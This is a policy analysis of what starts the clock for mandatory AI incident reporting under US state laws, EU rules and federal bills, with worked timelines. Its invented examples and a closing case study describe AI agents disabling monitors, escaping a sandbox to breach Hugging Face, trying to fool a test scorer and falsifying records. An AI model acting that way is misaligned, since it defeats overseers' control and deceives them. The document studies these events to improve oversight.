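# When an AI incident counts as determined: what should start the clock for mandatory reporting

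## From event to report: how a reporting trigger works

Incident reporting means telling a public authority about an accident, failure or attack, usually because a law requires it. Aviation, medicine and banking have long had such duties, but they are new for artificial intelligence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists four jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

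A reporting law usually sets a deadline, and the reporting trigger is the fact or state of knowledge that starts it running. The choice of trigger hardly matters when an aircraft crashes on a runway, because the event, its discovery and the conclusion that it was an accident all fall within the same hour. But an AI developer may notice odd behaviour in a model, spend weeks working out whether the model, a user or an ordinary software fault caused it, and only then decide that the episode fits the legal definition. California's law counts from discovery, Illinois's from reasonable belief, and New York's from either determination or reasonable belief. These moments can be more than a month apart.

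### The stages of an incident

Wei and Heim use "incident" for both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The date of an incident can be hard to establish. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Commission's reporting template includes a start date, an end date and a date of detection without formally defining them, so the "end" could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They also list as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

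The next step is a first signal. AI companies run automated classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs, run slower classifiers on the exchanges that the fast ones flag, and periodically review stored logs. A failure that only the log review can catch will not surface until the next review. These checks miss some failures entirely. In a 2025 analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. When harm is spread thinly over many users, the developer may learn of it only through complaints, police reports or the press.

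Monitoring systems produce large numbers of alerts, many of them false, so a signal becomes awareness only when somebody at the firm reads an alert and takes it seriously. The firm then investigates what happened, what caused it, and how much harm it did. Next, it determines whether the facts meet the legal definition of a reportable incident, which is as much a question for lawyers as for engineers. If they do, the firm files a report. Many regimes split this into a short preliminary report, filed before the facts are settled, and fuller reports later.

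The order can vary. If the first signal is a newspaper story, the firm may learn of the harm well before it knows what its own system did.

### Trigger, threshold and window

The number people usually quote from a reporting law, such as 72 hours or 15 days, is the reporting window, which is the time a firm has to report once the deadline has started. The trigger sets when that window opens. A separate reporting threshold sets how serious an event must be for the law to require any report.

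An example from European payment services shows all three. The Financial Stability Board's *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023) surveyed financial authorities' rules around the world, including the European guidelines then in force for payment firms. The threshold in those guidelines was a "major" incident, defined as one that, among other tests, affected more than 50,000 customers or a quarter of the firm's customers. The trigger was the firm's classification of the incident as major, and the window for reporting was four hours from then. A regulator could have changed any one of these without changing the others.

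Regulators vary definitions, timelines and triggers separately, which is one reason firms complain. The law firm Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) summarises a US Homeland Security review that listed the three as distinct problems. Thresholds ranged from "substantial loss" down to "disruption". Reporting windows ranged from hours, at agencies concerned with national security, to two months for some consumer privacy reports.

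### Four kinds of trigger

Under an occurrence trigger, the reporting period starts when a listed event happens or when someone notifies the firm of it, whatever the cause. Indonesia's central bank, for example, required payment firms to report within one hour of a disruption. This approach avoids disputes about who knew what, but the deadline may pass before the firm notices the event, making its report automatically late. The Financial Stability Board sees some benefit in that risk because it gives firms a reason to invest in faster detection. Very few of the authorities it surveyed had chosen an occurrence trigger.

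A suspicion trigger starts the clock when the firm has grounds to suspect that a reportable event has occurred or that its product caused harm. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority took this approach when it told banks to report "suspected or confirmed" cyberattacks.

A discovery trigger starts the clock when the firm becomes aware of the incident. The European securities regulator gave trade repositories, which keep records of derivatives contracts, 24 hours from that point to report. But "aware" is ambiguous, because a firm can know that something has gone wrong without knowing that the law covers it.

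A determination trigger starts the deadline when the firm concludes that what happened meets the legal definition. The Financial Stability Board calls the nearest equivalent a "threshold trigger", an unfortunate name because it confuses how serious an incident is with when the deadline starts. The Board also describes the starting point in two ways, as the time when the impact reaches the threshold and as the time when the firm judges that it has, which can be weeks apart. The Board argues that this trigger can handle "slow-burn" incidents, which look trivial at first and grow, but it worries that firms will interpret the criteria differently. One remedy is to require a report when an incident is *likely* to cross the threshold, which starts the deadline earlier, when the firm is less certain.

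Regulators also write hybrid rules, which may count the deadline from detection but apply only to serious incidents. The firm then has to work out whether an incident is serious before the deadline passes, and must guess if it can't. The Board expects such rules to lead to late, unnecessary and missing reports.

### How sure must the firm be?

Suspicion, reasonable belief and determination are increasing degrees of certainty. The best-known definitions of the first two come from cases about police powers, in which courts decided how much an officer must know before making an arrest or a search. These definitions are a guide to what the words mean in a reporting statute, but a court could interpret the words differently there.

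Suspicion is the lowest standard. In *Hussein v Chang Fook Kam*, a 1970 decision of the Privy Council in London, Lord Devlin described it as a state of conjecture or surmise where proof is lacking, and placed it "at or near the starting point of an investigation". Reasonable belief is a higher standard, met when the known facts would justify the belief in a reasonable person. The Supreme Court of Canada, in a 1984 judgment that Alexi's *What is the test for reasonable grounds for a search?* quotes, located it at "the point where credibly-based probability replaces suspicion". It still falls well short of proof. *Reasonable and Probable Grounds*, a Canadian legal commentary, draws on a later case to place it below even a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would suffice if nobody answered it. Determination is the highest standard, and it also differs in kind because it is an act by the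 firm, whereas suspicion and belief depend on the evidence in front of the firm.

Australian privacy law uses two of these steps in sequence. Under section 26WH of the *Privacy Act 1988*, as published by AustLII, an organisation with reasonable grounds to *suspect* a serious data breach must assess it. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, once the organisation has reasonable grounds to *believe* that the breach occurred, it must notify the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable.

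Moving from one step to the next takes work. In its 2024 proposal for a 72-hour rule, the US cybersecurity agency CISA acknowledged that firms may need "some limited time to conduct preliminary analysis" before they reasonably believe an incident has occurred (quoted in a commentary on JD Supra). The same commentary contrasts this with a Defense Department rule that covers activity that "may have" occurred, a standard much closer to suspicion.

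Discovery can fall at different points on this scale. It can mean noticing the first credible sign of an incident, which is close to suspicion, or, on a stricter reading, knowing that a reportable incident has happened, which is close to determination. If a statute doesn't define the word, firms and regulators are left to argue over where between these two points it falls.

Knowledge of an incident can be actual or constructive. FindLaw's *Knowledge*, from Merriam-Webster's law dictionary, defines actual knowledge as direct and clear awareness. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a firm as knowing because it would have known it if it had taken reasonable care. Some reporting rules include constructive knowledge, so a firm cannot avoid them by leaving its alerts unread. For example, the US health-privacy rule on the government site eCFR treats a breach as discovered on the first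 day that the organisation knew of it, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence".

A rule may also need to specify whose knowledge within a firm counts. The US securities regulator's rule for exchanges and similar bodies, which the Financial Stability Board cites, starts the reporting duty when "responsible" personnel have a reasonable basis to conclude that an incident has occurred. Under that wording, a junior engineer's suspicion would probably not trigger the duty.

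### The arithmetic of delay

What matters to an authority is how long after the event it hears. If the firm uses its whole window, then:

total delay = time from event to trigger + length of window

Assuming that firms use the whole reporting window is reasonable. The Financial Stability Board observes that when a rule sets a deadline, firms tend to report close to it.

In this invented case, on day 0 an AI agent working inside a customer's network switches off part of the software that monitors it. On day 3, a scheduled log review raises an alert about missing records. The engineer who reads it suspects the model, though a logging fault would explain the gap equally well. On day 6, her team rules out a logging fault and confirms that the monitor was off, so the firm knows that it has an incident, but not who or what caused it. By day 10, the team has recovered commands that make the model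 the probable cause, which is enough for a reasonable belief that the incident is reportable. On day 40, after a full reconstruction and a legal review, the firm formally finds that the incident is reportable.

| Trigger | Deadline starts | Report due with a 72-hour window | Report due with a 15-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Day 0 | Day 3 | Day 15 |
| Suspicion | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 18 |
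| Discovery | Day 6 | Day 9 | Day 21 |
| Reasonable belief | Day 10 | Day 13 | Day 25 |
| Determination | Day 40 | Day 43 | Day 55 |

Here, the firm took 34 days to get from discovery to determination. A 15-day rule that runs from discovery therefore requires a report by day 21, about three weeks before the day-43 deadline under a 72-hour rule that runs from determination. Because the 72-hour window is 12 days shorter, that rule leads to an earlier deadline only if the firm makes its determination less than 12 days after discovery.

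The Financial Stability Board recommends shorter windows where the trigger depends on the firm's own assessment, because by then the firm has done part of the analysis. Existing rules follow this pattern slightly, and most windows are 24 hours or less whether or not the trigger depends on an assessment. Shortening the window makes sense when a bank can assess an incident in an afternoon. It does very little when the assessment takes a month, because shortening a three-day window can't make up for a 34-day delay.

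The discovery row is also the most open to dispute. A regulator might say that the firm discovered the incident on day 3, when a person read the alert. The firm might answer that until day 10 it knew only of an outage. Constructive knowledge adds another possible date. If a competent firm would have reviewed its logs daily and seen the gap on day 1, the 15-day deadline would have expired on day 16, not day 21. But a firm relying on its own later date would not have reported by day 16, so in a case like this the doctrine puts the firm in breach after the fact. It speeds up reports only to the extent that fear of being in breach makes firms watch their systems more closely.

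### What the report is for

No trigger is best for every purpose, because authorities want reports for different reasons. Among the financial authorities that the Financial Stability Board surveyed, 96% used reports to understand or coordinate the response to incidents across the sector, and 87% used them to help manage the effects on the firms involved. For such emergency response, a vague report on day 6 is more useful than a thorough one on day 43. An early report is also more useful for warning others, since a second developer whose model has the same flaw may only need to hear that the flaw is suspected.

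Learning requires more detail, especially a reliable account of the cause, which favours a later report. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a reporting system can reveal harms that regulators did not anticipate. A firm that reports only after matching an event to a listed category is unlikely to report many such harms.

To hold a firm accountable for harm, or for failing to report it, an authority needs a starting date it can prove. An event often leaves evidence of its date outside the firm, while the date of a determination is recorded in the firm's own files and is partly under its control. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few try to serve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine stop volunteering information. They suggest that a government that wants both may have to run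 separate systems.

Speed and detail are easier to reconcile, because a company can file a short preliminary report first and a full explanation later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that deadlines which assume a finished root-cause analysis will yield unreliable reports or impose unrealistic burdens. The Forum represents firms that would have to do the reporting, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but its objection is fair against any rule that demands a full explanation within days. The objection is much weaker against a short first notice. Under the European Commission's template, the initial report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report gives the definitive cause.

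## What AI laws say starts the clock

California, New York and Illinois all require AI developers to report a "critical safety incident". Much of New York's text repeats California's word for word, but the sentence that sets when the reporting period starts is one of the few that differ, and Illinois has a third version.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to frontier developers, meaning firms that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires these firms to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". The section doesn't define "discovering", a word that has also caused trouble in data-breach law. The Office's filing page, *Transparency in Frontier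 Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists what firms must submit but does not explain when the 15 days begin. The only regulations the reporting section mentions are ones designating federal rules that firms may follow instead.

New York sets a shorter window and two triggers. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a report within 72 hours of either "a determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred or the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may make the rules needed to implement the Act, so it could define both triggers.

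Illinois's SB 315 has only the second of these triggers, with the same 72-hour deadline. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Under the belief wording, the deadline runs from the moment the firm learns certain facts, whether or not anyone there has drawn the conclusion those facts support. A safety team that has seen all the evidence can't postpone the deadline by declining to form a view. But the firm must actually have learned the facts. Constructive knowledge isn't enough, so evidence in a log that nobody has opened doesn't count.

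All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. In California and New York, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, once it discovers that a critical safety incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone. New York puts this discovery trigger in the same subdivision as its other two triggers.

Neither California nor New York gives its regulator an easy way to check whether a report is on time. Both states' forms must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the firm's internal use of a model. Neither statute requires the date when the firm discovered the incident, came to believe it had happened or made its determination. If a firm files a report on 1 June about an event on 1 March, an official cannot tell from those items whether the firm met the deadline.

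### How New York came to have two triggers

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also had two triggers, but they were different. It gave a large developer 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it, or after learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The first trigger, discovery, would usually have started the deadline at about the same time as the second, reasonable belief, or soon afterwards, so including both made little difference.

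Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, as is common in New York. At the time, her office described a duty to report within 72 hours of *determining* that an incident had occurred. The announcement did not mention reasonable belief, so a firm that read nothing else would have expected the clock to start only at determination.

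The amending bill, which became law in March 2026, replaced "learning of the safety incident" with "a determination" and kept the belief trigger from the 2025 bill almost unchanged. This looks like a compromise between the governor's version and the original. The change also separated the two triggers, which had been close together in time.

### Which date governs in New York?

In the invented case in the previous section, the report is due on day 13 if the deadline runs from reasonable belief and on day 43 if it runs from the determination. The Act does not specify which of the two starts the clock.

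A firm's lawyer could argue for the later date because a rule that someone must act within one period or within another can mean that meeting either deadline is enough. On that reading, though, the belief trigger would have almost no effect. It could matter only if the firm never made a determination, and even then the firm could reply that the determination period had not yet begun.

Reading the sentence the other way means the determination trigger adds little. A firm that finds that an incident occurred will normally have had reasonable grounds to believe so beforehand, so the belief deadline will already be running. This is a real objection, because courts prefer to give every word in a statute some effect, but the determination trigger would still have some uses. A cautious firm might classify an event as a critical safety incident on thin evidence, before the facts would justify a reasonable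 belief. The trigger would also make a missed deadline easier to prove, because a signed finding has a date on it, while a regulator may struggle to show which facts an engineering team knew on a given day. The firm would have no excuse for failing to report within 72 hours of that date.

The determination trigger may have another use. The belief trigger refers to what "the frontier developer" learns, but the determination trigger refers only to "a determination" and does not name who makes it. Most readers will assume the developer does. A regulator could argue that a finding by an outside auditor or another authority also counts, in which case the determination could come before the belief trigger is met. That would be awkward if the developer did not know of the finding, and a court might well reject the argument.

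The law is better read as starting the clock on the earlier date. A legislative finding at the start of the New York State Senate's text calls timely reporting "essential to ensure that public authorities are promptly informed" of emerging risks. Letting firms wait for their own conclusion would serve that purpose badly. The drafting history also supports the earlier date, since the legislature kept the belief trigger even though it had a description from the governor's office that didn't include one. No court can have ruled on this yet, because the duty has not begun. Until a court rules or the new office makes a rule, a careful firm will count from the earlier date, though a firm that wants more time can argue for the later one.

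### Causal words in the definition

Even the belief trigger can start late, because of what the firm has to believe. California and New York define a critical safety incident as any of four things (the italics mark words about cause or risk):

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that *results in* death or bodily injury;
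- harm *resulting from* the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model *causing* death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a manner that *demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk*.

Three of the four kinds of incident require harm and a causal link between that harm and something that happened to, or through, the model. A firm that determines one of these three has occurred is therefore making a causal finding, even if it thinks of this as legal classification. If the standard is reasonable belief, the firm must reasonably believe that the causal link exists too.

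The weight-theft category shows how much time this can add. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in January and the developer notices within a day. Nobody has been hurt, so neither state requires a report under that category. In June someone uses the stolen copy to sabotage a factory, and a worker is injured. The theft now qualifies, but the developer can't monitor a copy running on someone else's computers. It may learn of the injury from the news without learning which model the attacker used. The 72 hours would begin only when the developer had facts connecting the injury to the theft. By then the theft, which other developers would most want to hear about, could be many months old.

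"Catastrophic risk" has its own causal test. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If a developer's agent ran inside a customer's system, the developer would have to separate the model's contribution from the customer's code before it could be sure the category applied.

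Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt. Whether it applies depends on what the episode *demonstrates*. If a model deletes a log entry, the firm has to decide whether the model was hiding its actions or tidying a directory, and then whether that behavior raises the risk of a catastrophe. Reasonable engineers could disagree about both. New York's definitions don't explain "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control".

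The categories also weaken the 24-hour rule. It applies only to a critical safety incident, and a theft of weights or a loss of control counts as one only after somebody has died or been injured. On a literal reading, a developer that has lost control of a model and expects deaths tomorrow has no duty under the rule today, unless the model also deceived it in the way the deception category describes. Most firms would surely call the authorities anyway, but the legislatures presumably meant the rule to cover this situation.

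### Europe: a causal trigger with a latest date

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses causation. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are mostly firms that develop AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. They must report a "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

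The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". In any case, it must report no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the serious incident. This limits how long the provider can spend investigating the cause before reporting.

The Act shortens the final deadline for the most serious cases. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of the law that harms people in several member states. It is ten days after a death, and the main trigger also comes earlier, because the provider must report as soon as it *suspects* a causal relationship. The provider may file an incomplete first report and complete it later.

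In an invented example, an AI system manages a city's traffic signals and a driver dies in a collision on day 0. The city tells the provider on day 4. On day 6 the provider's engineers find a fault in the signal timing that might explain the crash. Because they now suspect a link, the report is due at once. If they had found nothing and were still looking, the backstop would require a report by day 14.

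This design has a weak point because a serious incident is, by definition, one that an AI system led to. A provider could argue that on day 4 it knew only of a *collision*, and that it became aware of a *serious incident* only when it knew that its system had played a part. The backstop would then start only once the provider had made that finding, even though it is meant to limit how long the finding can take. This reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording that the latest date applies "in any event", but the text does not rule it out.

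The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, published in September 2025, interprets "indirectly" broadly. In one example, a system misreads a medical image, and a doctor who relies on the reading harms the patient with the wrong treatment. A human decision between the system's output and the injury therefore does not rule out indirect causation. This widens what providers must report and gives them more to investigate, since they may have to find out how far the doctor relied on the system.

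The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty covers only systems that those rules classify as high-risk, so postponing the rules would in practice postpone the duty too.

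The large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents come under a separate part of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", with no set number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that firms can sign to show compliance, gives specific deadlines in days.

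| What happened | Article 73: latest report | Code of Practice: latest first report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

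The deadlines are the same length but start at different moments. Article 73 counts from awareness of the serious incident, while the Code counts from when the firm learns that its model was involved. If a power grid fails on Monday and the developer learns on Friday that its model was running in the control room, the Code's two days start on Friday. This is reasonable for the maker of a general-purpose model, which can't investigate every power cut in Europe. However, a developer that keeps poor track of where its models run will have later deadlines than one that keeps good track. After the first report, the Code requires updates at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

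### The federal bills

The two main reporting proposals in the US Congress both start the clock at reasonable belief. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which set a reporting deadline of 15 days. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. The following month Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor that shortened the deadline to 72 hours, which the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* called "probably a good call".

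The successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), starts its 72-hour clock when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. This is New York's belief trigger without the determination trigger. The subsection is headed "Discovery of a critical safety incident", but discovery starts only the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. The wording of that deadline differs slightly from the states' version. California and New York refer to a developer discovering that an incident *poses an imminent risk*, while the federal bill counts from when the developer discovers *the incident* that poses the risk. If a developer discovered a seemingly harmless incident on Monday and it turned dangerous on Thursday, a strict reader could say that the federal deadline expired on Tuesday.

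The FRONTIER bill's larger departure is in its definition. It has the same four categories but removes the words about death and injury from the theft and loss-of-control categories, so stealing the weights is enough to require a report. In the January theft described above, the developer would have had to report within 72 hours of learning the facts that pointed to the theft, without having to connect it to an injured worker in June. The report would come months earlier, a bigger difference than any choice between discovery, belief and determination could make in that case. The deception category still requires materially increased catastrophic risk.

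The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give a developer seven days from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), citing a press release from Moran's office, describes this as seven days from "discovering" the activity, which is a different trigger. Unlike New York's wording, the bill's depends on what the developer believes rather than what its facts would support, so a firm that had the evidence but had not reached a conclusion could argue that its seven days had not begun.

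Moran's bill makes much more reportable than the others do. It covers behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting to evade human oversight", whether or not it causes harm or poses a catastrophic risk. It also covers dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to speed up large cyberattacks. A capability, unlike an event, has no obvious date, so the deadline would presumably run from whichever test result convinced the firm that the model had it.

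The bill also covers near misses, if serious harm was reasonably likely and was avoided "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. This again requires a firm to establish causation, since it must work out why the harm did not happen and show that its controls played no part. A firm that trusts its controls will tend to conclude that they prevented the harm.

Moran's bill has the best-drafted paperwork requirements of the group. Firms would include causes and suspected attackers only "to the extent known at the time of submission" and would file supplements later. They would also have to give the date or approximate period when they discovered the information, a detail the state forms leave out.

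Neither bill is close to a final vote, as far as the record shows. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was introduced on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Kelley reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing in late August for a September committee markup and new language on containing models (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of 17 September, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June, with no amendments.

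The FRONTIER bill would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations on frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. If Congress passed the bill in that form and the courts applied it to those three laws, the argument over New York's "or" would lose most of its importance.

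### What a late report costs

In California and New York, every frontier developer must report, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, face a civil penalty for failing to. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York. Illinois also provides for civil penalties, and like New York it gives private citizens no right to sue. Under New York's Act, a large developer that reports an incident can still argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

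Both federal bills would count each day of a continuing violation as a new violation, with a maximum penalty per violation of $1 million under the FRONTIER Act and $2 million under Moran's bill. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Because penalties accrue daily, the trigger date affects how much a firm can owe. The table uses the invented case again, with discovery on day 6, reasonable belief on day 10 and determination on day 40. The assumptions are that the incident is reportable under each law, and that the firm is large, has no earlier violations, actually holds the belief on day 10 and files on day 43.

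| Law or bill | Report due | Filed on day 43 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Day 21 | 22 days late | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, if the earlier date governs | Day 13 | 30 days late | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, if the later date governs | Day 43 | On time | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Day 13 | 30 days late | About $30 million |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Day 17 | 26 days late | About $52 million |

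The state penalties are small for a company with billions in revenue, and once it has missed the deadline, the maximum for that violation does not rise with further delay. Under the federal bills, moving the date of reasonable belief from day 10 to day 20 would save the firm up to $10 million or $20 million, so the firm and the government would have good reason to dispute what its engineers knew and when.

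## Why the cause of an AI incident can take months to establish

Most of the reporting duties described above depend on a causal link between an AI system and a harm. Establishing that link is slow partly because "the AI caused it" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four questions about cause

Suppose an AI agent manages a warehouse's stock, and a day's orders disappear. The question of *origin* is whether the agent sent the delete command. The *counterfactual* question is whether the warehouse would have lost the orders anyway, perhaps because a faulty backup script was about to wipe the same file. The question of *contribution* is how much the agent's action mattered compared with other causes, such as a manager's decision to let it delete files and software that didn't require confirmation. The question of *future danger* is whether the episode shows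 that this agent, or others like it, could do something much worse.

These questions can have different answers. If the script would have wiped the file an hour later, the agent made no difference to the final loss. But the agent did delete the orders, and an agent that deletes files without being told to is still a worry.

| Question | Evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: did the system produce the output or take the action? | Activity logs with times and model identifiers; matching traces at the victim's end | The developer or the firm using the system; the victim |
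| Counterfactual: would the harm have happened without it? | Reruns; data on similar cases where no AI system was involved | The developer for reruns; hospitals, employers or nobody for comparison data |
| Contribution: did it matter materially beside human choices and other software? | Instructions, permissions, settings, tool records, witnesses, expert judgement | Split between the developer, its customer, the user and the makers of other software |
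| Future danger: does the event show increased risk? | Reruns under varied conditions, training records, expert judgement | The developer, and any outsiders it lets in |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need: full logs of every component's inputs and outputs, the exact model version and settings, a history of recent changes, and details of each tool the agent used. Some of this is stored on the user's own computer, and some is later deleted. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing unless the law required it. If somebody complains 60 days after an incident, the log needed to establish its origin may no longer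 exist.

Complete records don't guarantee that the cause can be found either. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT's model excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the training records but wrote only that several changes in combination "may have played a part".

Reruns help with the counterfactual question, but language models generate text partly at random, so a single rerun proves little. If a fault appears with probability *p* on each run, the chance that *n* independent reruns all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, 1,000 reruns will miss it about 37% of the time, and an investigator needs roughly 3,000 to cut that chance to 5%. That many reruns is easy for a chatbot's answer but may be impossible for an agent that worked for several days alongside hundreds of others.

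### Hugging Face: from May to August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in late August.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Models in training pass notes to one another and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this |
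| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in the research network | On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that models have gained administrator-level control of an internal system | OpenAI takes the system offline, but its incident leaders miss the significance of the notes |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI |
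| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts it out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | The public learns that an AI agent did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI has not connected the breach to its own models |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to compare evidence with Hugging Face | Both companies see the likely link |
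| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role | The public |

The source of the intrusion remained unknown for a week after it ended because each company had only part of the evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI had the models' records but no particular reason to search them for Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI made the connection when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its models had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. If Hugging Face had kept quiet about the intrusion, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect it to its models.

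Even then, OpenAI said only that it had "determined the activity was likely related". It published the next day on that basis, before much of the explanation was available, and later revised parts of the account. OpenAI (2026) first described one of the models as "pre-release", then corrected this a week later to a research prototype that it had never meant to release. The initial post also said the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions. Five weeks later, an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded instead that the models mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

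Nobody has suggested that the same breach would have happened that weekend without OpenAI's models. It is harder to establish how much each factor contributed. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the way the test requires, and Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks led models to look for ways to cheat. Other people had left working passwords exposed on the internet. OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue in June and restart in July. Each of these helps explain the breach, but the models' part in it is still material.

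On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's law, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The outside review, which contained evidence that models had falsified some of their own records, appeared 16 days later. The office may have had private information. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson had said the company was in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. But if the office relied on the public account, it did not yet have the best evidence about deception when it ruled out a category that depends on deception.

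The outside review had narrow terms. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research. On 29 July they agreed seven questions with OpenAI, covering which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged them. The review covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May. Its terms also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, so the reviewers could not examine how the company had acted on what it knew.

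OpenAI's technical report fills part of that gap. It gives the dates of the earlier alerts and says that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". But this is the company's account of its own conduct, and the reviewers did not check it. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, which could go further.

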